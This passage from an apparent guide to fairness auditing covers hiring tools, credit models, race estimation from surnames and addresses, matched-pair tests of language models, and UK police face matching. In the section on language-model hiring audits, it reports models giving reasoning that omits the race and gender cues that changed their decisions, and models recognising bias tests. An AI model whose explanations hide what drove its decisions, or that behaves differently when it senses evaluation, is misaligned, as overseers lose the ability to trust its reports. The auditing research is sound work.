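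Records of applicants also omit everyone who never applied. Suppose 1,000 men and 100 women apply for technical jobs, and the employer selects 30% of each. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if women make up 40% of qualified people in the area, about 440 of the 1,100 applicants might have been women. An advertising algorithm may have shown the job mostly to men, or an online form may have discouraged women from applying.

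The auditor can compare the applicants with the local labour market and check who saw the advert and who abandoned the form. Labour-market figures are cheap to obtain but rough, and the two sides will argue over who counts as qualified. The figures are better at showing that something needs explaining than at proving discrimination.

### Pooled records

Combining records from many jobs gives an auditor a larger sample, but it can conceal a difference between groups or create one. Suppose one office selects half of its applicants and another selects a tenth, and each treats men and women identically. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the first office, and 200 men and 800 women apply to the second, the two offices together select 42% of men and 18% of women. The combined impact ratio is 0.43, although the ratio at each office is 1.

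Bommasani and colleagues found the opposite effect in real records. They examined 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All were scored by pymetrics, the vendor whose software Wilson and colleagues had audited. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the findings. Across all positions, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

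The researchers analysed each position separately and found an adverse impact on Black applicants in about one in ten, even after correcting for multiple tests. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. Grouping the positions by occupation hid nearly all of this adverse impact.

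The study probably understates the problem. More than 60% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups the researchers examined, and only 772 positions had enough data for the analysis of Black applicants. The records end in 2022, so they don't show how the vendor's current models perform.

New York City's rules allow a vendor to pool several customers' data in one audit. An employer that already uses the tool may rely on the result if it contributed its own records. On this evidence, an employer should also ask for its own figures, broken down by job and site. The drawback is that this breakdown produces smaller groups and more tests. A useful compromise is to compare people within each site and then average those comparisons, giving larger sites more weight. This would remove the false gap in the two-office example. The auditor should also publish each site's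 results, because opposite biases at two sites could still cancel out in the average.

### Changes during the period

Gaps between groups can change even if nobody changes the model. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on 2013 records to predict complications after surgery in US veterans' hospitals, then tested them every quarter until 2023. The data covered 1.7 million operations. The researchers built the models for the study, basing them on a widely used risk calculator, so the results show how patients and care changed rather than how a particular product performed.

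The original pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but its accuracy fell further for Black patients. Recalibrating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. Updates to other models narrowed some gaps and widened others.

The measures also moved in opposite directions, with the pneumonia model's calibration gap between men and women shrinking while its accuracy gap grew. The calibration gap shrank because predictions got worse for men, so the change was not an improvement. An auditor should therefore track each group's results as well as the difference between groups.

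An auditor who reports results separately for each version of a model has fewer records for each result. Davis and colleagues had to leave out patients who were neither Black nor White because there were too few of them once the data were divided by quarter.

Continuous monitoring can detect a change sooner than a yearly audit. *KAISEN* (2026) applies a method called CUSUM to clinical models, though it presents this as an early trial rather than a validated tool. CUSUM adds up small deviations until they become hard to dismiss. A hospital might keep this running total, in percentage points:

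New total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this month's gap − the normal gap − 1)

If the alarm threshold is 5 and the gap stays 2 points above normal, the total grows by 1 a month and the alarm goes off in the sixth month. If the gap stays 4 points above, it goes off in the second month. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false ones, and staff have to investigate every alarm.

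Frequent checking creates the same problem as testing many groups. Someone who calculates an ordinary 95% interval every week will eventually see a false alarm. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that update their estimate after each decision, including some with error limits that hold at all times simultaneously. The latter suit an auditor who wants to check results at any time, but they usually take longer to give a firm answer. In the experiments in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), a continuous test that used only final decisions was rarely wrong but often inconclusive.

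### Staff decisions mixed with the model's

A fair final result can hide a biased model. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, and recruiters consider only those it recommends. They advance 60% of the recommended men and 80% of the recommended women, so 24% of each group gets an interview. The overall impact ratio is the product of the ratios at the two stages:

0.75 × 1.33 = 1.00

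The recruiters have compensated for the tool, perhaps without knowing it. But the employer now depends on them to keep doing so, and some qualified women never reached them. Under the EEOC's guidelines, agencies would usually not have examined the tool separately, because the hiring process as a whole had no adverse impact. New York City's rules allow the auditor to count either the tool's classification or the people who move forward. Here the first count gives a ratio of 0.75 and the second a ratio of 1.

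The remedy is to calculate the rates at every stage, which requires logs that save the tool's recommendation before anyone can change it. Customers also use the same recommendations differently. Some pymetrics clients saw two categories, while others saw three colours or five tiers. An auditor with only the vendor's records can't tell who got an interview.

Even complete logs don't show what recruiters would have decided without the tool. To find out, the employer can hide the score for a random tenth of applications, including ones the tool would have rejected, and have recruiters judge them from the CV alone. With 10,000 applications a year and five minutes for each CV, this would take about 83 hours. Recruiters would also read some applications that no person would otherwise have read.

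## Estimating differences when group membership is unknown

An auditor can't compare selection rates by race or disability if nobody recorded who belongs to which group, and sometimes the law restricts collecting that information. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rules that implement it, generally forbid lenders to ask about race, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is home mortgages, for which another law requires lenders to collect data on race. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) describes the ban as a way to stop malicious lenders from discriminating on purpose. The ban also leaves auditors of car loans without the data they need to compare these groups.

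In other fields the obstacles are practical. Health plans lack data on the race of most members because it is expensive to collect and members fear that answering will lead to discrimination, as Kallus, Mao and Zhou explain in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). Researchers studying the pymetrics hiring records also lacked usable race data for most applicants. Some organisations also prefer not to know, because an employer that records ethnicity can calculate an impact ratio, and a rejected applicant's lawyer can demand to see it.

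### Ways to obtain the data

Asking people which group they belong to is usually the most accurate method. For disability it is often the only one, because almost nothing about disability can be inferred from a name and address. According to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018), even US lenders may ask, if answering is voluntary and the answer doesn't affect the application and is used only to check compliance.

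Employers should ask about group membership when people apply, on a form that the decision-makers can't see, because asking later can bias the estimate. Suppose an employer selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B, and surveys applicants only after telling them the result. If 80% of the successful applicants reply but only 40% of the rejected ones do, the selection rates among respondents are 46% and 33%. Even if everyone answers truthfully, the estimated impact ratio (group B's rate divided by group A's) is 0.72 instead of the true 0.67.

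Official records can supply some of the missing data on group membership. North Carolina's voter register, for example, contains names and self-reported race. But it leaves out people who aren't registered to vote, matching by name produces errors, and privacy rules often stop government agencies from sharing better records.

A trusted third party can hold the answers instead. The employer sends it a code and a result for each applicant, and applicants give it their ethnicity under the same code. The third party returns each group's selection rate, but never an individual's answer. It should withhold rates for groups of two or three people, because these could reveal who they are. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes this as more transparent and statistically reliable in many cases than estimating race. But someone has to set up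 and pay for the third party, and applicants can still decline to answer.

Estimation needs only information that the organisation already has, which is why auditors so often use it.

### Surname and address

The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Meta's correction for housing ads relied on estimates of this kind. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) set out its own version in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014):

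1. Look up the person's surname in a census list, which gives the share of people with that name in each of six racial and ethnic groups.
2. Match the address to a small census area.
3. For each group, find the share of its national adult population that lives in that area.
4. Multiply the two shares for each group, then divide each product by the sum of all six, so that the results add up to 100%.

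In symbols, for race *r*, surname *s* and area *g*:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

The CFPB works through the case of a person named Smith who lives in California. It uses the whole state to keep the example simple.

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group's US adults living in California | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
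| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| Native American | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

The products add up to 8.06%, so the probability that this Smith is Black is 1.34 ÷ 8.06, or 16.6%. The surname alone would give 22.2%. The address lowers the figure because California has 12% of all US adults but only 6% of Black adults.

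In the third step, it is easy to mistakenly use the share of Californians who are Black instead of the share of Black adults who live in California. That would count each group's national size twice and put the probability for this Smith at about 4%. A reviewer can check an audit for this mistake by recalculating one case.

The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. That isn't quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near one another.

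The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications whose applicants had stated their race. The AUC (1 is perfect) was between 0.94 and 0.97 for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants, but only 0.68 for Native American and multiracial applicants, too low for a useful audit of either group.

The test also left out 12% of the original applications, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. Those applicants are unlikely to be typical, because the list omits many rare minority surnames, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) reports that BISG also performs worse for younger people, which matters if the auditor is studying first-time job applicants.

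An auditor then has to turn probabilities into groups. She could classify everyone with at least an 80% probability of being Hispanic as Hispanic. In the CFPB's sample, 11,073 people had said they were Hispanic. This rule classifies 8,314 people as Hispanic, including 1,084 who had said they were not. Alternatively, she could use the probabilities as weights, so that the Smith in the table counts as 0.72 of a White person and 0.166 of a Black person. Adding up the weights gives 11,516 Hispanic applicants, only 4% too many. But even when a method gives an accurate count of a group, its estimate of how a system treats that group can be wrong.

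### Errors that shrink a gap

Suppose two equally large groups have selection rates of 30% and 20%, and the estimates put a random 20% of each group in the other one. The observed rates are then:

Group A: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%

Group B: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 22%

The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.79 because each labelled group now includes some members of the other. If the errors are random, an auditor who knows the error rate can recover the true gap. Here the error rate is 0.2, so the measured gap is 1 − 2 × 0.2, or 60%, of the true gap, and dividing the measured 6 points by 0.6 gives the true 10.

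The distortion is worse when one group is small. With 900 people in group A, 100 in group B and the same error rate, the group labelled B consists of 80 actual members of B and 180 members of A. Its observed selection rate is 26.9%, compared with 29.7% for the group labelled A. The ratio is 0.91, so a system that clearly fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

Xin and colleagues found the same mixing in data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They estimated race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and gave each person the single most likely label. The method labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, almost a third, as White. They assigned each voter the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same postal area. By self-reported race, Black voters' assigned premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'.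 Mixing the groups, by itself, reduced the gap to $1.71.

### Errors that exaggerate a gap

When Xin and colleagues compared the actual premiums by estimated race, however, the gap for Black voters rose to $3.42, while the gap for Asian voters fell from $2.04 to $1.77. One method had overstated the gap for one group and understated it for another in the same data.

This happened because the method's errors depended on where people lived. A Black person in a mostly White area is more likely to be labelled White than one in a mostly Black area. If premiums are higher in mostly Black areas, the people the method labels as Black are disproportionately those who pay more. The effect is probably stronger in this dataset than it would be in many audits, because the premiums could vary only by area, age and sex. A system that scores individuals has more ways to treat neighbours differently.

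Chen and colleagues explain the problem with two invented neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The high-income one has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the low-income one has 30 of A and 70 of B. A lender approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who labels people by their neighbourhood's majority group counts every approval as A and every refusal as B, and reports a gap of 100 points.

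Weighting gives the right answer in that case. Each person in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, which produces rates of 70% and 30%. But weighting works only if the lender treats neighbours from different groups alike. Suppose it approves 80% of A and 60% of B in the high-income neighbourhood, and 40% of A and 20% of B in the low-income one. The true gap is 36 points, but the weighted estimate is only 19 because weighting assigns both groups the same approval rate within each neighbourhood. The estimate therefore leaves out the unequal treatment of neighbours, which is probably what the auditor most wants to find.

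Both errors appear in real records. Chen and colleagues used census areas to estimate race in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, then compared these estimates with the race applicants had reported. Cut-offs exaggerated the gaps in approval rates, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased both the exaggeration and the share of applicants left without a label, which rose from 6.5% to 63%.

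An automated system gives people with identical inputs the same decision, whatever their group. Chen and colleagues show that weighting is therefore accurate in large samples if the estimate of group membership uses every input that determines the decision. To make that estimate, an auditor would need another dataset that contains all those inputs as well as people's race, and such datasets are rare. The result also covers only the system's own output, not the decisions of recruiters who overrule it.

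*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) offers a different correction, called BIRDiE. It assumes that a person's surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, address and the other recorded characteristics are taken into account. Differences in outcome between surnames in the same area then provide information about differences between races. The assumption may be reasonable for a tax calculation, but it is doubtful for a hiring system that reads names on CVs, because the system might penalise the surname itself.

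The best check is to ask a random sample of applicants which group they belong to and compare their answers with the estimates, separately for selected and refused applicants. A few hundred answers can show whether the errors are linked to the outcome, but they don't measure the errors precisely enough to correct the results for a small group.

### Reporting a range

Kallus and colleagues prove that surnames and addresses generally aren't enough to determine the gap between groups, even with unlimited records, because many different gaps fit the same data. They therefore recommend calculating bounds, the smallest and largest gaps consistent with the data.

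At the second lender, for example, the auditor sees 74 approvals in the high-income neighbourhood, where 70 members of group A and 30 of group B live, but not who received them. Between 4 and 30 must have gone to group B, because A has only 70 members and B has only 30. In the low-income neighbourhood, group B could have received any number of the 26 approvals. Group B's total is therefore between 4 and 56 out of 100 people, and group A's is between 44 and 96. The gap in approval rates could be anything from 92 percentage points in A's favour to 12 in B's.

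More informative data narrow the range. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group and the numbers of approvals stayed the same, the gap would have to be between 38 and 58 points in A's favour. The auditor could then report a disparity without assuming anything about how the lender treats neighbours.

In practice the bounds can be very wide. Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to estimate race. The bounds always contained the true gap but never excluded zero. The records had no surnames, so the researchers could not use full BISG, which might have done better. The method worked better on an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Genetic data predicted race well enough to show that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose for Asian patients who needed one.

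Kallus and colleagues call any single estimate "fundamentally spurious", which seems too harsh. A single figure is useful if the report states the assumption behind it and gives the bounds that hold without that assumption. Readers can then decide whether they believe the assumption, for example that the lender treats neighbours alike. If the bounds include zero, the auditor should report that the records are not enough to determine whether there is a disparity, not that she found none.

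These bounds reflect only missing information, so the auditor also has to allow for chance. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) warns that an ordinary confidence interval covers sampling error in the outcomes but leaves out uncertainty in the race probabilities.

### The law on sensitive data

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so an auditor can compare men with women under the ordinary rules. Estimating ethnicity from surnames is unlikely to avoid the restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait can fall into the special categories.

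Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act made an exception allowing providers of high-risk systems, but not deployers, to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The exception now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble explains that a deployer's actions can cause bias too.

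All of them must meet the same conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
- No "other parties" receive the data or have access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
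- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Read literally, the ban on access by "other parties" stops an employer that relies on Article 4a from giving ethnicity data to an independent auditor or a trusted third party. The employer might argue that its auditor is not an "other party", because the GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes contractors that process data on an organisation's behalf. But such a contractor must follow the employer's instructions, which is hard to reconcile with independence. It is safer for the auditor to write the analysis, watch the employer's staff run it on the employer's servers and take away only totals. Explicit consent from applicants may offer another legal route, if they can refuse without consequences.

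Article 4a allows deployers to test for bias but does not require it, so an employer that never looks at ethnicity does not breach the article.

US regulators have used estimates to bring cases. In 2013 an analysis based on BISG supported a $98 million settlement with Ally, a car lender, over its treatment of minority borrowers. Critics questioned whether estimates could justify such large penalties, and later research on mortgages partly supported them, finding that BISG could exaggerate gaps. Federal guidelines still told bank examiners to consider such methods when a lender had no recorded data, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025).

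The CFPB has since given up the main legal reason for making these estimates. In April 2026 it announced that it would no longer apply disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its effects, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). The dispute over Upstart's model depended on that doctrine. The change took effect on 21 July, but it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

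Xin and colleagues note that Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers and a New York insurance circular both contemplate inferring race when insurers have no data on it. They warn that tests based on inferred race could hide real disparities or show false ones, and would use the results to decide where to investigate further, not as proof of discrimination.

### The privacy objection

Someone who leaves the ethnicity question blank may not want an employer to guess the answer. The guess could leak, or a manager could use it to discriminate. It may also be wrong, and a wrong label can be offensive in itself. The EU's data-protection authorities raised related concerns in January 2026, while lawmakers were still debating Article 4a. According to the National Law Review, they wanted bias testing with sensitive data to stay strictly necessary, clearly limited and subject to robust safeguards.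 Mondaq reports that they also said simplifying the AI Act must not weaken fundamental rights.

Supporters of testing reply that hiding demographic data doesn't prevent discrimination. The care-management algorithm was biased even though it never used race, and the researchers could measure that bias only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. The European Union similarly treats detecting and correcting bias as "a substantial public interest" because it protects people from discrimination.

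Another reply is that measuring a group is different from labelling a person. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* argues in its title that gender estimates can be valid for measuring groups even if using them to label individuals is illegitimate. An auditor can keep the two uses separate by working with probabilities instead of labels, withholding them from anyone who makes decisions, and deleting them after calculating the totals. These steps address most of the worry about misuse, but not the complaint of someone who never agreed to take part.

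Asking applicants which group they belong to deals with that complaint better and usually gives more accurate data. An employer that is free to ask should do so, and estimate group membership only for those who don't reply. It should tell applicants beforehand that it may make these estimates and let them opt out. If many opt out, the results will be less certain, and the auditor can widen the bounds to reflect this.

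## Testing with matched pairs and controlled samples

In a matched-pair test, an auditor submits two cases that are alike except for one sign of group membership, such as the name on a CV, and compares the results. Because the auditor invents the applicants, she doesn't have to estimate anyone's ethnicity. Fair-housing groups in the US were already using this method by the 1960s. They sent a Black tester and a White tester with similar incomes to ask about the same flat, to see whether the landlord told both of them it was available.

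Economists adapted the idea to job applications. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

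### How to run the test

An auditor of a hiring tool would work through these steps:

1. Write realistic CVs, many of them close to the tool's threshold. A name is unlikely to change the result for a candidate who is far above or below it.
2. Copy each CV and change one sign of group membership. Use dozens of names for each group, because any single name may also suggest an age or a social class.
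3. Choose at random which member of the pair goes in first. If the tool ranks candidates in a list, randomise their places in the list too.
4. Submit both CVs through the employer's live version. Give them different contact details, assigned at random, so that the tool doesn't discard the second as a duplicate. Save the raw scores as well as the decisions.
5. Submit some control pairs in which both names come from the same group. Any differences between them show how much the tool's answers vary anyway.
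6. Count the pairs in which only one member succeeded.

A contract that allows 20,000 queries lets an auditor test 10,000 matched pairs, and no recruiter has to read them. Someone who tests without permission needs the legal protection described earlier.

Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 pairs, each with a man's name on one CV and a woman's on the other. The tool selects both members of 270 pairs and neither member of 635. It selects only the man 60 times and only the woman 35 times:

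Gap = (60 − 35) ÷ 1,000 = 2.5 percentage points

McNemar's statistic = (60 − 35) ÷ √(60 + 35) ≈ 2.6

McNemar's test uses only the 95 pairs with different results, because the name changed nothing in the other 905. If names didn't matter, those 95 pairs would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 60 to 35 would occur only about 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points.

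Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because the two CVs in each pair show the same qualifications, so qualifications cannot explain a gap in selection rates. The tool selected 33.0% of the men and 30.5% of the women. With 1,000 men's CVs and 1,000 unrelated women's CVs, the same rates would give a z-statistic of only 1.2, because differences in the quality of the CVs could easily explain the gap. The tool also passes the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of 0.92.

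The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor makes all 1,000 pairs from 20 basic CVs, one unusual CV can produce unusual results in 50 pairs, so she has to group the pairs by CV when she calculates the uncertainty.

### What a change of name can miss

A matched-pair test shows whether a tool responds to the sign that the auditor changed, but it can miss a tool that disadvantages the group through some other feature. One example is the screening system that marks down career gaps labelled "maternity leave". If the auditor changes only the names, both CVs in a pair have the gap or neither does, so they get the same score and the tool passes, even though women who have taken maternity leave still lose interviews.

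The care-management algorithm would also have passed a matched-pair test, because changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score. Auditors can find that kind of bias in records of what happened to real people, and an auditor who has those records should use both methods.

She can also vary other signs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which language models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other work showing that the prose of a CV can reveal an applicant's identity even without the name.

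Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added membership of a college alumni group to anonymous CVs. The models favoured members from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college may also suggest prestige or a region, so the result alone doesn't prove that race was the reason. The researchers' best evidence that it was race is that the gap shrank when they suppressed the models' internal signals for race, which they had identified from separate data.

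Evidence about a career gap is even harder to interpret, because an employer can argue that someone with two years out of work has less experience. A matched-pair test can't show whether that justifies the lower score.

### Audits of language models in hiring

Gao, Jiang and Yan tested fourteen language models on 6,006 real US job adverts. For each advert, they made four pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. They asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview, using all 24,024 pairs.

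GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose only the candidate with a White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with a Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results would not be statistically significant after correcting for fourteen tests. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

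Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias and then reduced it. That is plausible, but the "before" group has only one model. Size may matter as well as age, since a small Llama model from July 2024 had the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names, while a bigger one released four months later had almost none.

Karvonen and Marks changed the setting as well as the names. They gave models real CVs from the information technology sector and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero. They then added details such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With material from Meta's page, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) selected Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often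 than White candidates with the same CV. The gap for an open model from Mistral rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the settings, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

It was hard to predict what would trigger the bias. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gap stayed about the same when they deleted it.

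The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the researchers changed the details indicating race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. An employer that checks a tool by reading its explanations would probably have missed this.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less bias. They sent 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black- and White-sounding names was 0.2 percentage points, and the interval around that estimate excluded a gap much above half a point.

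### Why the audits disagree

Differences between models can't fully explain the studies' different results, because both 2026 studies included Qwen3.5. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black-sounding names by 1.04 points, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear gap when they pooled it with four other models. Pooling may have hidden a small bias in one model, or the difference may come from the prompts and profiles.

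The gap in selection rates also depends on how many candidates score near the threshold. Suppose a tool takes 2 points off a score out of 100 when a name sounds Black. With a threshold of 60, only candidates who would otherwise have scored between 60 and 62 lose out. If 6% of candidates are in that band, the gap is 6 percentage points. With a threshold of 90, perhaps only 1% are close enough to lose out, and the gap is 1 percentage point. The raw scores would show the same 2-point bias in both cases. Karvonen and Marks had a related problem when they asked for the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone, so they had to use an older version.

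The format of the question can also affect the result. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage but did not find it. They found that being listed first moved a candidate up about a tenth of a place in the ranking, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first could mistake this order effect for racial bias.

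Models may also recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under different names, then asked what the request had been for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked all the copies equal, but they did the same with candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't by themselves show that the models were hiding preferences. When the researchers mixed the names among applications of varying quality, the models described the request as a bias test only about 2% of the time. Auditors of ranking tools should disguise their pairs in this way.

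Even careful researchers can accidentally mismatch their pairs. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests, new wording appeared to lower the ratings of Black-sounding names by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, but those names had been attached to weaker applications. The effect disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications.

Someone commissioning a matched-pair test can check it by planting faults, as they can with a red team. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero.

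None of these researchers tested a product that employers can buy. A vendor adds its own instructions, may remove names, and may combine the model's answer with fixed rules. The employer then supplies the job description and picks a threshold. If a paragraph from a careers page can create a gap of several points, any of these steps can create or remove one. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Tests of the model alone wouldn't settle such a case for either side.

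The auditor should submit her matched pairs through the employer's own account, using its real adverts and settings. If the vendor removes names before the pairs reach the model, a test that varies only names will show no gap regardless of how the model behaves, and she will have to vary something that does reach the model.

### The police face-matching test

Testers of face recognition use a controlled sample instead of matched pairs, because nobody can change the ethnicity of a face and keep everything else the same. The sample is a set of people whose identity and demographic group the testers already know. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) used such a sample to test the algorithm that British police use to search custody photographs. The government commissioned the test and published the results in December 2025.

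Police forces make about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software compares it with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. It gives each comparison a similarity score and can be set to return only those above a threshold.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. Testers photographed them in the style of custody pictures and with ordinary cameras and phones, and the volunteers also took selfies. The NPL searched for these faces among about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches, the volunteer was in the database and the software should have found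 them. In the other 3,914, the volunteer was absent, so any match was a false positive.

| Threshold | Correct match found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
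| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, so there was no difference between groups. At 0.80, it wrongly returned someone in 5.5% of searches for Black volunteers, but almost never for White ones. Most of that difference came from searches for Black women, as the rate for Black men was 0.4%. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 therefore creates a racial difference in false positives even if the algorithm stays the same.

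A ratio can mislead here too. At 0.80, the rate for Black volunteers is more than 100 times the rate for White ones. At 0.70, it is only about four times as high, but the gap has grown from about 5 percentage points to 39.

A high threshold makes the software miss more correct matches. At 0.90, it found the correct match for 97.9% of Asian volunteers, 91.3% of White volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers. Police also use the system to identify missing and dead people, so a missed match can do harm. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise on these figures. The NPL considered the differences in false positives at that threshold too small to test for significance, but they could still do harm over 25,000 searches a month.

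A false positive affects someone in the database, whom the police may then investigate, rather than the person in the submitted picture. The two are usually of the same ethnicity and sex, so which groups suffer most also depends on whose pictures the police submit. When the NPL adjusted its results at 0.70 to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested, Black women's share of the top false matches fell from 37% to 9%, and White men's rose from 4% to 29%.

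The test used the same version of the software as the police but not the same conditions. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, while a picture from a security camera may be blurred, and the real database is about 100 times larger, which gives the software many more chances to find a false match. The rates in the table can't be read as rates in police work. The pattern is probably more general. The NPL had earlier tested a different company's algorithm for the Metropolitan Police, and found no significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above, according to MCTD, a research centre at Cambridge. At 0.58 and 0.56, false positives did differ significantly between groups, as Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports. (Scores from two algorithms are not comparable, so 0.6 in one may be stricter than 0.8 in another.)

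### Who sets the threshold

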